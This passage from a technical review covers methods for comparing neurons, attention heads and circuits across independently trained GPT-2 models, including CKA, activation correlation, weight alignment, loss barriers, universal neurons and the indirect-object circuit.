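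With ordinary layer normalization, G must also leave the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place. Subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along this direction, so a rotation that moved it would make the model remove a different component. After the conversion to RMSNorm there is no mean to subtract, so any rotation works. Because of this freedom, comparing two residual streams number by number fails.

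### Measures of similarity

*Matched cosine similarity* compares two weight vectors **u** and **v** by the angle between them:

cos(**u**, **v**) = **u**·**v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

To compare two layers, one computes this similarity for every pair of neurons, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and reports the average over the matched pairs. This works badly unless the residual streams are aligned first, because two neurons with the same function in different models otherwise have incoming weights in unrelated coordinates, and the cosine similarity of those weights will be close to zero.

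The token vectors can be used to find a rotation that aligns the streams. Both models use the same vocabulary, so row 15496 stands for "Hello" in each. If the matrices R_A and R_B contain the corresponding rows of the two models, the best rotation is the orthogonal matrix O that minimizes ‖R_A − R_B O‖. The exact solution is O = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of R_Bᵀ R_A.

Even after alignment, some similarity is due to chance. The cosine of two random vectors in 768 dimensions is typically within a few hundredths of zero, but the highest cosine between one vector and 3,072 random candidates is usually about 0.13. The pairing also gives every neuron a partner, even those with no real counterpart.

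*Activation correlation* avoids the problem of coordinates by comparing what neurons do on the same text. If neuron *i* in one model has activations aₜ on tokens *t*, and neuron *j* in the other has bₜ, their Pearson correlation is

ρ = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(bₜ − b̄)²)

Reordering the neurons or rotating the residual stream does not change the set of correlations, but the choice of text does. A high correlation shows only that two neurons are active on the same tokens, and their effects on the output may still differ. Searching for the best partner favours chance matches here too, so *excess correlation* subtracts a baseline from randomly mixed neurons to correct for this.

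A single extreme token can also create a correlation between two neurons. Suppose their activations on 1,000 tokens are unrelated, except that on one token both are 100 standard deviations above their usual level. Their correlation is then about 0.91. This is another reason to leave out the first position, where GPT-2's activations are unusual.

*Linear CKA* (centred kernel alignment) compares whole layers without pairing anything. Let X hold one model's activations, with a row for each token and a column for each dimension, after subtracting each column's mean. Let Y hold the other model's activations for the same tokens. Then

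CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either set of activations, or multiplying all of it by a constant, doesn't change the score, so CKA suits the residual stream well.

CKA's value is hard to interpret, though, because unrelated activations get a high score when there are too few tokens. For random activations in *p* dimensions on *n* tokens, CKA is about p/(n + p). In GPT-2 small, where *p* is 768, two unrelated residual streams would score about 0.43 on 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 on 100,000.

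Outliers can also inflate CKA. For random activations on 10,000 tokens, the score should be about 0.07, but it rises to about 0.84 if one token's vector is 30 times as long as the others in both models. GPT-2 amplifies the vector at the first position, so every text contributes such an outlier unless the comparison leaves out that position. A high CKA between two GPT-2 models may then mean only that both have an attention sink.

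CKA can also be low for heads that do the same thing. Suppose a head's queries vary equally in all 64 dimensions, and we multiply one query dimension by 10 and divide the matching key dimension by 10. The head behaves exactly as before, but CKA between its old and new queries is only 0.20. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, likewise warn that one can change CKA considerably with little effect on what a network does, and they found that CKA is sensitive to outliers.

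CKA can miss a difference in a feature that matters but varies little, because directions with high variance dominate the score. It is a useful rough summary of a layer if the comparison uses many tokens, omits position 0 and includes a baseline. It can't establish that two models share any particular feature.

Each of these measures needs a test on a case with a known answer. One such test is to reorder the neurons and heads of a single GPT-2, rotate its residual stream, and compare the result with the original. A correct alignment procedure should recover a perfect match, so any mismatch comes from an error in the procedure.

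### How well alignment works

A stricter test of an alignment is to average the two models' weights and check whether the averaged model still predicts well. If the models differ only in ways that don't affect their outputs, a perfect alignment would make their weights identical, so the average would predict as well as either model.

Researchers usually measure this by the *loss barrier*. They mix the weights of models A and B in all proportions, from all A to all B, and record how far the loss rises above the level expected from the originals:

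barrier = max over λ of [ L(λA + (1 − λ)B) − λL(A) − (1 − λ)L(B) ]

Here L is the loss and λ is A's share of the mixture. If the barrier is close to zero, the models have *linear mode connectivity*.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced *weight matching*, which reorders one model's neurons to make its weights as similar as possible to the other's. Reordering neurons was enough to remove the loss barrier between some image classifiers. A transformer's weights can also be changed in other ways without affecting its output, and later work included these in the search. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used rotations inside the attention heads, and Theus and colleagues used rotations of the residual stream.

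Theus and colleagues also developed *learned matching*, which starts from the alignment found by weight matching and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the loss of the mixed model. The method only applies changes that leave each original model's predictions the same.

They tested this on two GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on BookCorpus. Both were smaller than GPT-2 small, with 6 layers and 512 dimensions. Li and Shen used Pythia models, including a pair with 160 million parameters, 12 layers and 768 dimensions, much like GPT-2 small. One was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a version of the Pile without duplicates. Li and Shen's *dual learned matching* adjusts both models instead of holding one fixed.

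| Method | Barrier, reduced GPT-2 pair (Theus and colleagues) | Barrier, Pythia-160M pair (Li and Shen) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 4.35 | 6.28 |
| Activation matching | 4.04 | not tested |
| Weight matching | 1.57 | 6.04 |
| Learned matching, residual stream reordered only | 1.58 | not tested |
| Learned matching | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Dual learned matching | not tested | 0.18 |

For the reduced GPT-2 pair, alignment removed about 90% of the barrier. At the worst point, the unaligned mixture gave the correct token about 1% of the probability expected from the original models. Learned matching raised this to about two thirds. Theus and colleagues report "low- and zero-loss" paths, but only the image models reached zero. The GPT-2 result comes from a single pair, so it doesn't show how much the barrier varies between seeds.

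Rotation seems essential. When Theus and colleagues allowed only reordering in the residual stream, learned matching did no better than weight matching. They also found that learned matching mainly corrected the rotation and left the pairing of neurons and heads almost unchanged. Li and Shen let learning alter their pairings and report that none changed. Weight matching may already have found the right pairs, but Li and Shen also describe the pairings as hard to optimize, so learning may have been unable to find better ones.

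Weight matching alone is less reliable than the GPT-2 result suggests. Making two models' weights as similar as possible does not always make their average work. Matching barely helped the Pythia-160M pair, and it raised the barrier for the Pythia-410M pair from 4.99 to 5.65.

Dual learned matching adjusts both models, but Li and Shen prove that any alignment it reaches could also be reached by adjusting only one. Adjusting both only makes good alignments easier to find. When they switched from adjusting one model to adjusting both in their own improved version of learned matching, the Pythia-160M barrier fell from 0.27 to 0.18. A remaining barrier is therefore partly a failure of the search, and is not enough on its own to conclude that two models compute differently.

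The low Pythia figure may also make the alignment look better than it is. Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText and measured the barrier on held-out WikiText. The two original Pythia-160M models had perplexities of 71 and 65 on that held-out text. A mixture with only 10% of the second model's weights had a perplexity of 45, better than either original. Since the alignment cannot change the originals, this gain must come from fitting the mixtures to WikiText. The rise in loss to the worst mixture is about 0.57, rather than 0.18, when measured from the low points near the two ends of the path.

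Results on other tasks support this. For the pair with 410 million parameters, Li and Shen report that the original model scored 66% on PIQA, 82% on SciQ and 52% on ARC-Easy, while the aligned mixture scored 56%, 60% and 36%. PIQA offers two answers to each question, so guessing would score 50%. The mixture had lost much of the original's ability, even though the barrier on WikiText was only 0.37.

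Even a barrier of zero on every kind of text would not prove that two models have the same features. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) look for an order of neurons in which each model's weights barely respond to the other's activations, rather than one that pairs similar neurons. The merged network then carries out both computations side by side and combines their results. They successfully merged a classifier of handwritten digits with a classifier of clothing, which had been trained on entirely different images.

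These were wide image classifiers rather than transformers, and the method sometimes has to rescale the merged network's scores before the loss is low. It is unclear whether a merged GPT-2 could work in the same way. But the example shows that a low barrier doesn't by itself show that two networks share neurons. Establishing that they do requires checking whether the matched neurons are active on the same tokens and have similar effects on the output.

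## Comparing individual neurons

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Stanford GPT-2 models by looking for neurons in different models that are active on the same tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had such a counterpart, depending on the model, which suggests that retrained models do not work the same way down to individual neurons. They called the neurons with counterparts *universal neurons*, and most of the ones they examined had a clear function.

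### Finding each neuron's best match

Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens from the Pile's test set through the models, leaving out padding, line breaks and the token that marks the start of a text. For each neuron in model a, they computed the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in models b, c, d and e, then kept the highest correlation from each model.

GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so comparing two models takes about 9.7 billion correlations. Storing all the activations first would take about 39 terabytes at two bytes each. Gurnee and colleagues give 36 petabytes, which looks like a slip for terabytes. Instead of storing the activations, they kept running totals of each neuron's activations, their squares, and the products for each pair of neurons, which are enough to calculate every correlation at the end.

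To correct for chance matches, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations of each layer in the other model by a random matrix, which turns its neurons into random mixtures of one another. If a neuron matches some mixture as well as it matches any real neuron, then the other model has no individual neuron that does the same job. The *excess correlation* of neuron *i* is

ϱᵢ = ¼ Σₘ [ maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ̄(i, j) ]

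where *m* runs over the four other models, ρ(i, j) is the correlation with neuron *j* of model *m*, and ρ̄(i, j) is the correlation with mixture *j*. A neuron counts as universal if ϱ is above 0.5.

Suppose a neuron in model a responds to the names of months, and its best correlations in the other models are 0.85, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.81, which average 0.81. If its best correlations with mixtures average 0.24, its excess correlation is 0.57, so it is universal. The table compares it with three other invented neurons.

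| Invented neuron | b | c | d | e | Average | Mixtures | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Absent from e | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Weaker in e | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Resembles mixtures | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The second neuron is universal by this definition even though model e has no similar neuron. Such cases are probably rare, since the highest and lowest of a neuron's four best correlations in GPT-2 medium differ by 0.049 on average, and by 0.105 for universal neurons. Several neurons in model a can also have the same best match in model b.

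| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, model a | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 medium, model a | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

For GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues print 1.23% in both the preprint and the journal version, but 1,253 of 98,304 is 1.27%.

It is unclear why GPT-2 small has so many more universal neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer, but Pythia-160M has exactly as many neurons as GPT-2 small and less than a third as many universal ones. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests that the subtracted baseline may grow with model size, in which case a smaller share would not necessarily mean less universality. GPT-2 medium does have more mixtures to match against, but this can't explain the result for Pythia-160M either. GPT-2 small also contains more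 neurons with similar weights, and every near-duplicate of a universal neuron can add one to the count. The share of distinct functions that are universal could therefore be quite different from 4.16%, which is a share of neurons.

A neuron's best match in the other model tends to be at a similar depth. For larger models, Gurnee and colleagues suggest comparing only adjacent layers to save computation.

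### What universal neurons respond to

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token contains a digit. Each test splits the tokens into two groups, and its score is the fraction of a neuron's variance that the split explains:

score = 1 − [(1 − β) σ²(fail) + β σ²(pass)] / σ²(all)

Here β is the fraction of tokens that pass the test and σ² is the variance of the neuron's activation on each group. If a neuron's activation is 2 on every token with a digit and 0 on every other token, the digit test scores 1. If the neuron's activation is unrelated to whether a token has a digit, the test scores about 0.

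These tests and the manual inspection produced several families:

| Family | Active on | Where in the model (layers from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or piece of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet, a kind of unigram neuron | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | Not specified |
| Previous-token | Tokens that follow a particular token, such as a comma | Mostly layers 4 to 6 |
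| Position | Certain absolute positions in the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | No particular depth |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as places in Japan, medical abstracts or non-English text | Not specified |

Unigram neurons are the most common family, which is surprising because the model already looks up a vector for each token. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons add token information that doesn't fit in the vector. The same word can be written as different tokens, depending on its capitalization and whether a space comes before it, and near-duplicate neurons for a word sometimes respond to different tokens.

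Gurnee and colleagues built the families only from neurons above the threshold, so the families alone don't show that universal neurons are easier to interpret than others. The statistics they computed for all neurons and compared within each layer are better evidence. Universal neurons tend to have large weights, which suggests they are useful, since weight decay would otherwise shrink them. They also have a strongly negative bias, so they are active less often. The input to their GELU function is usually negative and occasionally very positive, as expected of a neuron that detects one specific thing. For most other neurons, this input roughly follows a bell curve.

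Gurnee and colleagues also explain why neurons with a single function should be easier to match. Suppose each neuron responds to two features picked at random from 1,000. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so the chance that any of another model's 36,864 neurons responds to the same pair is only about 7%. If each neuron instead responds to a single feature, a match is almost certain. In practice the features are not random, because the same features should be important in models trained on the same text, and important features are the most likely to have their own neuron.

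The measure itself may produce some of the statistical pattern. A neuron that is usually off and occasionally very active probably resembles few random mixtures, so its baseline is low and its excess correlation is higher.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) tests the link differently, by giving each neuron an interpretability score and checking whether high-scoring neurons have closer matches in other models. They do in GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama, though the relationship is weaker than in image models. The language models processed only single words, the 100,000 most common on Wikipedia, so the test provides little evidence about neurons that depend on context.

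### What neurons do to the output

A neuron's activations show when it is active but not what it does. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also examined the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream. Multiplying this vector by the output matrix gives the neuron's approximate direct effect on the scores of all 50,257 tokens.

Most neurons change these scores in no obvious pattern, but some have a clear pattern. *Prediction neurons* raise the scores of a group of related tokens, such as years from 1700 to 2050. *Suppression neurons* lower the scores of a group, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. *Partition neurons* divide the vocabulary in two, for example by raising the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest. Almost all universal neurons in the later layers belong to one of these types.

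These neurons are arranged similarly in all five GPT-2 medium models. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons take over near the end. Gurnee and colleagues found much the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This similarity covers far more of the network than matches between individual neurons do, but it is a weaker kind of agreement, because two models can both end with many suppression neurons even if few of those neurons have the same targets.

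*Entropy neurons* change how confident the model is but have almost no direct effect on which token it favours, despite their large weights. Gurnee and colleagues found the first one, neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, while examining the neurons with the largest weights. When they increased its activation, the residual stream became much larger. The final layer normalization then divided by a larger number, which shrank all the scores.

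For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three tokens give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. Halving the scores leaves the order unchanged but gives 67%, 24% and 9%. This makes the prediction less certain and raises its *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. A neuron one layer earlier writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886) and makes the prediction more certain. GPT-2 small has an even clearer pair of opposing neurons.

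Gurnee and colleagues set these activations by hand, so the experiment did not show how the model uses the neurons on ordinary text. In some cases, raising the neuron's activation lowered the entropy. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out more of the mechanism. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions have almost no effect on the token scores, and entropy neurons write almost entirely to those. The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, with and without the final normalization's divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. A GPT-2 with its layer normalization removed would lack this mechanism.

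One of the six, neuron 2378 in the last layer, is especially active when a passage repeats and the model becomes very sure of the next token. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its earlier average, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right but prevents a very large loss when the model is confidently wrong.

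Entropy neurons also appear in other model families, including Pythia and LLaMA2 7B, but normalization accounts for about 40% of their effect in Pythia, compared with about 80% in GPT-2. The training procedure may partly explain this difference. Stolfo and colleagues compared versions of Pythia-160M trained with and without dropout, and found that more of the stream's dimensions had little effect on the scores in the model trained with dropout. They did not test whether dropout also produces more entropy neurons. If it does, a GPT-2 trained with nanoGPT's default settings, which leave dropout off, could have fewer of them than the Stanford models.

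*Attention deactivation neurons* switch off an attention head by making it attend to the first token, from which most heads copy very little. To find them, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how much each neuron raises a head's attention score for that token:

h = (w_out W_Q) · k_first

where w_out is the neuron's output vector scaled to length 1, W_Q is the head's query matrix and k_first is the key of the first token. If a head splits its attention equally between the first token and everything else, raising the first token's score by 2 increases its share from 50% to 88%. What the head copies from other tokens shrinks to about a quarter of its former size.

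In GPT-2 medium, neuron 3594 in layer 4 had the highest score in its layer for head 0 in layer 5. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the neuron's contribution from that head's input, the head attended less to the first token and the head's output grew. They show five more such neuron-head pairs, all in model a, and don't report whether the matching neurons in the other four models control matching heads.

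### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used the Stanford checkpoints to follow neurons over time. They compared the five small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, which is 25%, 50% and 75% of training. Their share of universal neurons grew slowly and depended heavily on the threshold:

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
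|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early. Most of the growth had happened by the first checkpoint they examined, but that was a quarter of the way through training. The Stanford checkpoints start at step 10, so examining earlier ones could show much more precisely when these neurons appear.

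The 5.71% that Nandan and colleagues found at 300,000 steps isn't directly comparable with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found in the finished model, so the lower figure doesn't mean that universal neurons disappeared late in training. Nandan and colleagues used 5 million tokens instead of 100 million, and they compared model a with each of the other four models separately, then averaged the four shares of universal neurons. The invented neuron that is "weaker in e" would be universal in three of their four comparisons, but not by the original definition.

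More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. The rate was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in layers 2 to 5. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% at the earlier checkpoint to 5.56% at 200,000 steps. At least 3.8% of neurons (80% of 4.74%) were universal at both checkpoints, so up to about a third of the universal neurons at 200,000 steps were new.

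Nandan and colleagues attribute the losses to gradual drift in what neurons represent, but some losses could come from neurons near the threshold. A neuron whose excess correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as lost even though it has barely changed. The researchers don't report measuring the same checkpoint on two different samples of text, which would show how many neurons cross the threshold by chance. They also don't check whether a neuron that stays universal keeps the same partner.

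Even when persistence is high, a particular piece of knowledge may not stay in the same neurons. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) cites a study that traced 906 facts to individual neurons in another language model, OLMo-7B. The top 1% of neurons overlapped by at most 10.2% between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart. That study selected neurons by their importance to a fact, while Nandan and colleagues selected them by their similarity across models, so the two results are compatible. A finding that one neuron stores a fact may be less durable than a finding that a neuron is active after commas.

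Nandan and colleagues also *ablated* universal neurons, setting their outputs to zero while the model ran. This raised the loss and changed the predictions substantially, especially for neurons in the first layer. Ablating non-universal neurons had little effect.

The paper describes the second experiment as removing all the non-universal neurons. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 small hardly needs about 95% of its neurons, which is difficult to believe. The paper also calls these neurons "control" neurons, so perhaps only a sample was removed, but it doesn't give the sample's size. Even with equal numbers, the comparison would make universal neurons look more important because they have larger weights, and removing a neuron with large weights takes more out of the residual stream. A fairer control would match each universal neuron with a non-universal one from the same layer with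 similar weights. The experiment shows that universal neurons matter, but without such a control it doesn't show that their universality is the reason.

### What the count leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their excess correlation threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. In Nandan and colleagues' results, lowering it to 0.4 doubles the number of universal neurons, and raising it to 0.6 cuts the number by more than half. A claim that a neuron is universal is therefore more useful if it includes the neuron's excess correlation.

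Comparing single neurons also misses functions that are performed by one neuron in one model and by several in another. Suppose a neuron in model a is equally active on the names of all places in Canada, while three neurons in model b each respond to a different third of those names. Each of the three then has a correlation of about 1/√3, or 0.58, with the neuron in model a. If the baseline is 0.2, the excess correlation is only 0.38, so the neuron does not count as universal, even though the three neurons together reproduce its activations exactly.

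One could detect this by predicting the neuron's activation from a weighted sum of all the neuron activations in a layer of the other model, then checking the prediction on new text. Sparse autoencoders are another option, since they look for features that don't line up with single neurons. In their preprint, Gurnee and colleagues took the low share of universal neurons as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does. In the journal version, they dropped this conclusion and wrote only that few neurons pass "a certain threshold". The later wording is safer, because a low share of matches could also come from a strict threshold.

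Correlation can also overstate how similar two neurons are. Two neurons that respond to the same common word will be highly correlated even if one also responds to a rare French phrase and the other to a chemical name. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the near-duplicates they found within a single model, since few of these had almost identical weights.

The Stanford models differ only in their random seed, so a neuron that these studies call "universal" may not appear in models trained on different data or with a different procedure. For example, a neuron that responds to a phrase common in OpenWebText could easily count as universal but be missing from a GPT-2 trained on other text.

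### Matching OpenAI's neurons

Nobody appears to have published a neuron-by-neuron comparison between OpenAI's GPT-2 and a retrained model. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the attention heads of OpenAI's GPT-2 small with those of the five small Stanford models. *Complete or Sparse* matches GPT-2's neurons with those of other architectures. The best evidence of agreement is for one type of neuron. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, and Gurnee and colleagues found them in a Stanford model of the same size. Both models adjust their confidence in a similar way, but no one has checked whether their entropy neurons are active on the same tokens.

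This gap would be fairly easy to fill. Gurnee and colleagues explain that different model families are hard to compare because they split text into different tokens, but OpenAI's and Stanford's models use the same tokens. Gurnee and colleagues' code is public, and comparing an OpenAI model with a Stanford one would take about as much compute as comparing two Stanford models.

Checking a single neuron takes 36,864 correlations for each Stanford small model, plus another 36,864 for the random mixtures, whereas comparing all neurons takes 1.36 billion. If the neuron has a strong match in all five models, one can then look at the tokens on which it and each match are most active, and at those on which only one of the two is active. For a neuron in a late layer, one can also compare the direct effects on the 50,257 token scores, which needs no alignment.

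A weak match is harder to interpret because the seed is only one possible cause. Running the same search for model a against models b to e can help. If a similar neuron exists in all the Stanford models but not in OpenAI's, the seed is an unlikely explanation. Ablating the neuron in each model can test whether it has the same effect, but a small effect in one model doesn't prove a difference, since near-duplicate neurons may still perform the same computation.

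## Comparing attention heads and circuits

An attention head can match a head in another model in where it attends or in what it adds to the residual stream. Bali and colleagues compared where heads attend in 1,210 retrained models and found that heads in the middle layers match worst. Heads with similar attention patterns may still do different jobs, so finding a known circuit in another retrained GPT-2 takes further tests.

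### How stable attention patterns are

Bali and colleagues trained 26 versions of a GPT-2-style model. Twenty-four were small, with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer. Half of these had no MLPs, and half used the optimizer AdamW instead of Adam. They trained each small version 50 times from different seeds, on 2 billion tokens of C4, a public web corpus. The other two versions had the 12 layers and 12 heads of GPT-2 small, and they trained each five times on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText.

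These ten larger models have separate input and output embedding matrices, so their architecture doesn't exactly match GPT-2's. Their weights are public, so anyone can check whether a finding about an attention head holds in them as well as in the Stanford models.

The *stability* of a head measures how well its attention pattern matches the best candidate in each other model. Computing it takes four steps:

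1. Run two models on the same prompt and write out each head's attention weights as a table, with one row per token. The similarity of two heads is the cosine between their tables, each flattened into one long vector.
2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Compare the head with every head in the same layer of the other model, and keep the highest average.
4. Repeat this for all the other models with the same architecture and training procedure, and average the results.

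In symbols, the stability of head *h* is

S(h) = 1/(N − 1) · Σₙ maxⱼ meanₚ cos(A_h(p), A_j(p))

where N is the number of models, *n* runs over the others, *j* runs over the heads in the same layer of model *n*, and A(p) is a head's attention table for prompt *p*. No alignment of the residual streams is necessary, because attention weights refer to tokens and both models read the same ones.

In one 8-layer model, stability averaged about 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again towards the end. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was always between 40% and 80% of the way through. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models.

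Bali and colleagues then let each head match heads in any layer of the other model. The best match was still usually in the same layer, but middle-layer heads often matched heads in neighbouring layers. Anyone looking for a middle-layer head in another copy should therefore search a few layers on either side.

### How much of the score is chance

The stability score has no baseline for chance, so a score of 0.70 may not indicate substantial agreement. Unrelated heads score well above zero because attention weights are never negative and the first token can only attend to itself. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and a head that spreads its attention evenly have a cosine similarity of 0.68 on a five-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt.

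Bali and colleagues cut 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 words and found that stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer. They explain this by the greater variety of interactions between tokens in a long prompt. That may be right, but the stability score would also fall on longer prompts for two heads with nothing in common.

Attention sinks raise the score further. Here are the attention weights of two heads on a three-token prompt:

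| Token | Head A attends to tokens 1, 2, 3 | Head B attends to tokens 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0, 0.2 |

At the third token, head A splits the attention it doesn't give to token 1 between tokens 2 and 3, while head B gives none to token 2. The cosine similarity between their attention patterns is still 0.996, but it falls to 0.77 when attention to token 1 is left out.

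The effect is just as strong on longer prompts. Suppose that, at every token, two heads each give a share *s* of their attention to the first token and the rest to one other token, and that they never choose the same one. Apart from the first few rows, their cosine is about

s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

Two heads that agree only on the first token have a similarity of 0.99 if each gives that token 90% of its attention, and 0.69 if each gives it 60%. Vig and Belinkov found an average of 57% in OpenAI's GPT-2 small. If heads in the 8-layer models attend to the first token about as strongly, the similarity of 0.70 in the fifth layer could come from heads that agree on nothing else.

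Keeping only the best match also lets chance raise the scores, as it did for neurons. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from other layers, scores rose slightly, which they attribute to the larger number of candidates. Within a layer, a head is also more likely to have a good match by chance among 16 candidates than among 8.

Several heads can also share one match. Suppose all twelve heads in a layer of model A attend to the previous token, but only one head in model B does. Every head in A then has a perfect match in B, although eleven of B's heads do something that A's heads don't. Matching B's heads to A's instead would give a much lower score. Bali and colleagues present the lack of one-to-one matching as a convenience that simplifies the computation, but it means that a high score doesn't show that two layers contain the same set of heads.

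The study's closest thing to a baseline is a comparison of heads within a single model. Heads in the early and late layers resemble the other heads in their layer, while those in the middle layers differ more. Stability scores follow the same pattern, with a dip in the middle layers. A head from a layer where all the heads are similar will have a good match almost anywhere in the corresponding layer of another model, so the dip may partly reflect how varied the heads are. The study plots both within-model similarity and stability but does not subtract one from the other.

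These problems are fairly easy to reduce for a single head. Researchers can leave out the first position, rescale the remaining weights to add up to one, and report the average score of all candidate heads next to the best score. If the best head in the other model scores 0.95 and the average head scores 0.93, the match means very little.

### Weight decay, ablation and the residual stream

AdamW made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs. It made little difference in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. Perplexity barely changed, so Bali and colleagues recommend AdamW as a way to make circuits more reproducible without hurting performance.

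This comparison of Adam and AdamW tests the effect of weight decay, which was 0 in the Adam runs and 0.1 in the AdamW runs. For GPT-2 small, the learning rate also differed (0.00005 with Adam and 0.0001 with AdamW), so either change could explain the result. The smaller models are better evidence because their learning rate was the same with both optimizers.

Bali and colleagues suspected that large weights make heads unstable. Layers with larger query weights did tend to have lower stability, with correlations of −0.51 and −0.82 in the two GPT-2 small versions. The correlations of exactly 1 or −1 that they list for 2-layer models are uninformative, since two points always lie on a line. They also found that AdamW kept the heads' outputs smaller.

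Smaller weights could raise the cosine similarity between heads' attention patterns without making the heads more alike in function. Suppose one head gives three tokens 90%, 5% and 5% of its attention, and another gives them 5%, 90% and 5%. Their cosine similarity is 0.11. Halving both heads' raw attention scores changes the shares to about 68%, 16% and 16% for the first head and 16%, 68% and 16% for the second. The cosine similarity rises to 0.47, although the heads still favour different tokens. Weight decay may have made attention more diffuse in this way. Comparing how concentrated attention is in the Adam and AdamW models would help test this.

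The study also reports that unstable heads matter more in deeper layers. Bali and colleagues set each head's output to zero, measured how much perplexity rose, and correlated that rise with the head's stability within each layer. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to become more negative with depth. With only 12 heads in a layer, a correlation beyond ±0.58 occurs by chance about one time in twenty.

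Attention sinks may explain part of the negative correlation between a head's stability across models and its importance. Idle heads attend mostly to the first position, so they closely match those in other models and removing them does little harm. They would produce a negative correlation even if all useful heads were equally reproducible. Repeating the test without the first position would show whether the correlation remains.

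Bali and colleagues reported that the residual stream was much more stable than the heads. This is plausible because different sets of heads can add up to a similar stream. But they scored the stream with CKA and the heads with the cosine similarity of their attention weights. These scores are on different scales, so a higher score for the stream doesn't show that it is more stable. CKA can also be high for unrelated activations when there are few tokens.

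### The indirect-object circuit by role

Heads with similar attention patterns can have opposite effects on a model's output. *Interpretability in the Wild* describes an example in the best-known circuit in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Some heads attend to "Mary" and raise its score, while others attend to it in much the same way and lower its score. Comparing attention patterns on such sentences could therefore match a head that raises the score in one model with a head that lowers it in another.

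The circuit consists of 26 heads. Together they detect that "John" appears twice, steer attention away from it, and copy the remaining name. Researchers write heads as layer and number, both counted from 0, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. Each head has one of seven roles:

| Role | What these heads do in the example | How to recognize them in another copy |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Pass information about the first "John" to the word after it | They attend mainly to the preceding token, even in random text |
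| Duplicate-token (for example 3.0) | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position | In random text, they attend to an earlier copy of the current token |
| Induction | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first one, which also reveals its position | In a repeated random sequence, they attend to the token that came next last time and raise its score |
| S-inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and keep the name movers away from "John" | Replacing their signal makes the name movers attend more to the repeated name |
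| Name mover (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score | They directly raise the correct name's score and copy names in general |
| Negative name mover (10.7, 11.10) | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its score | They directly lower the correct name's score and do the reverse of copying |
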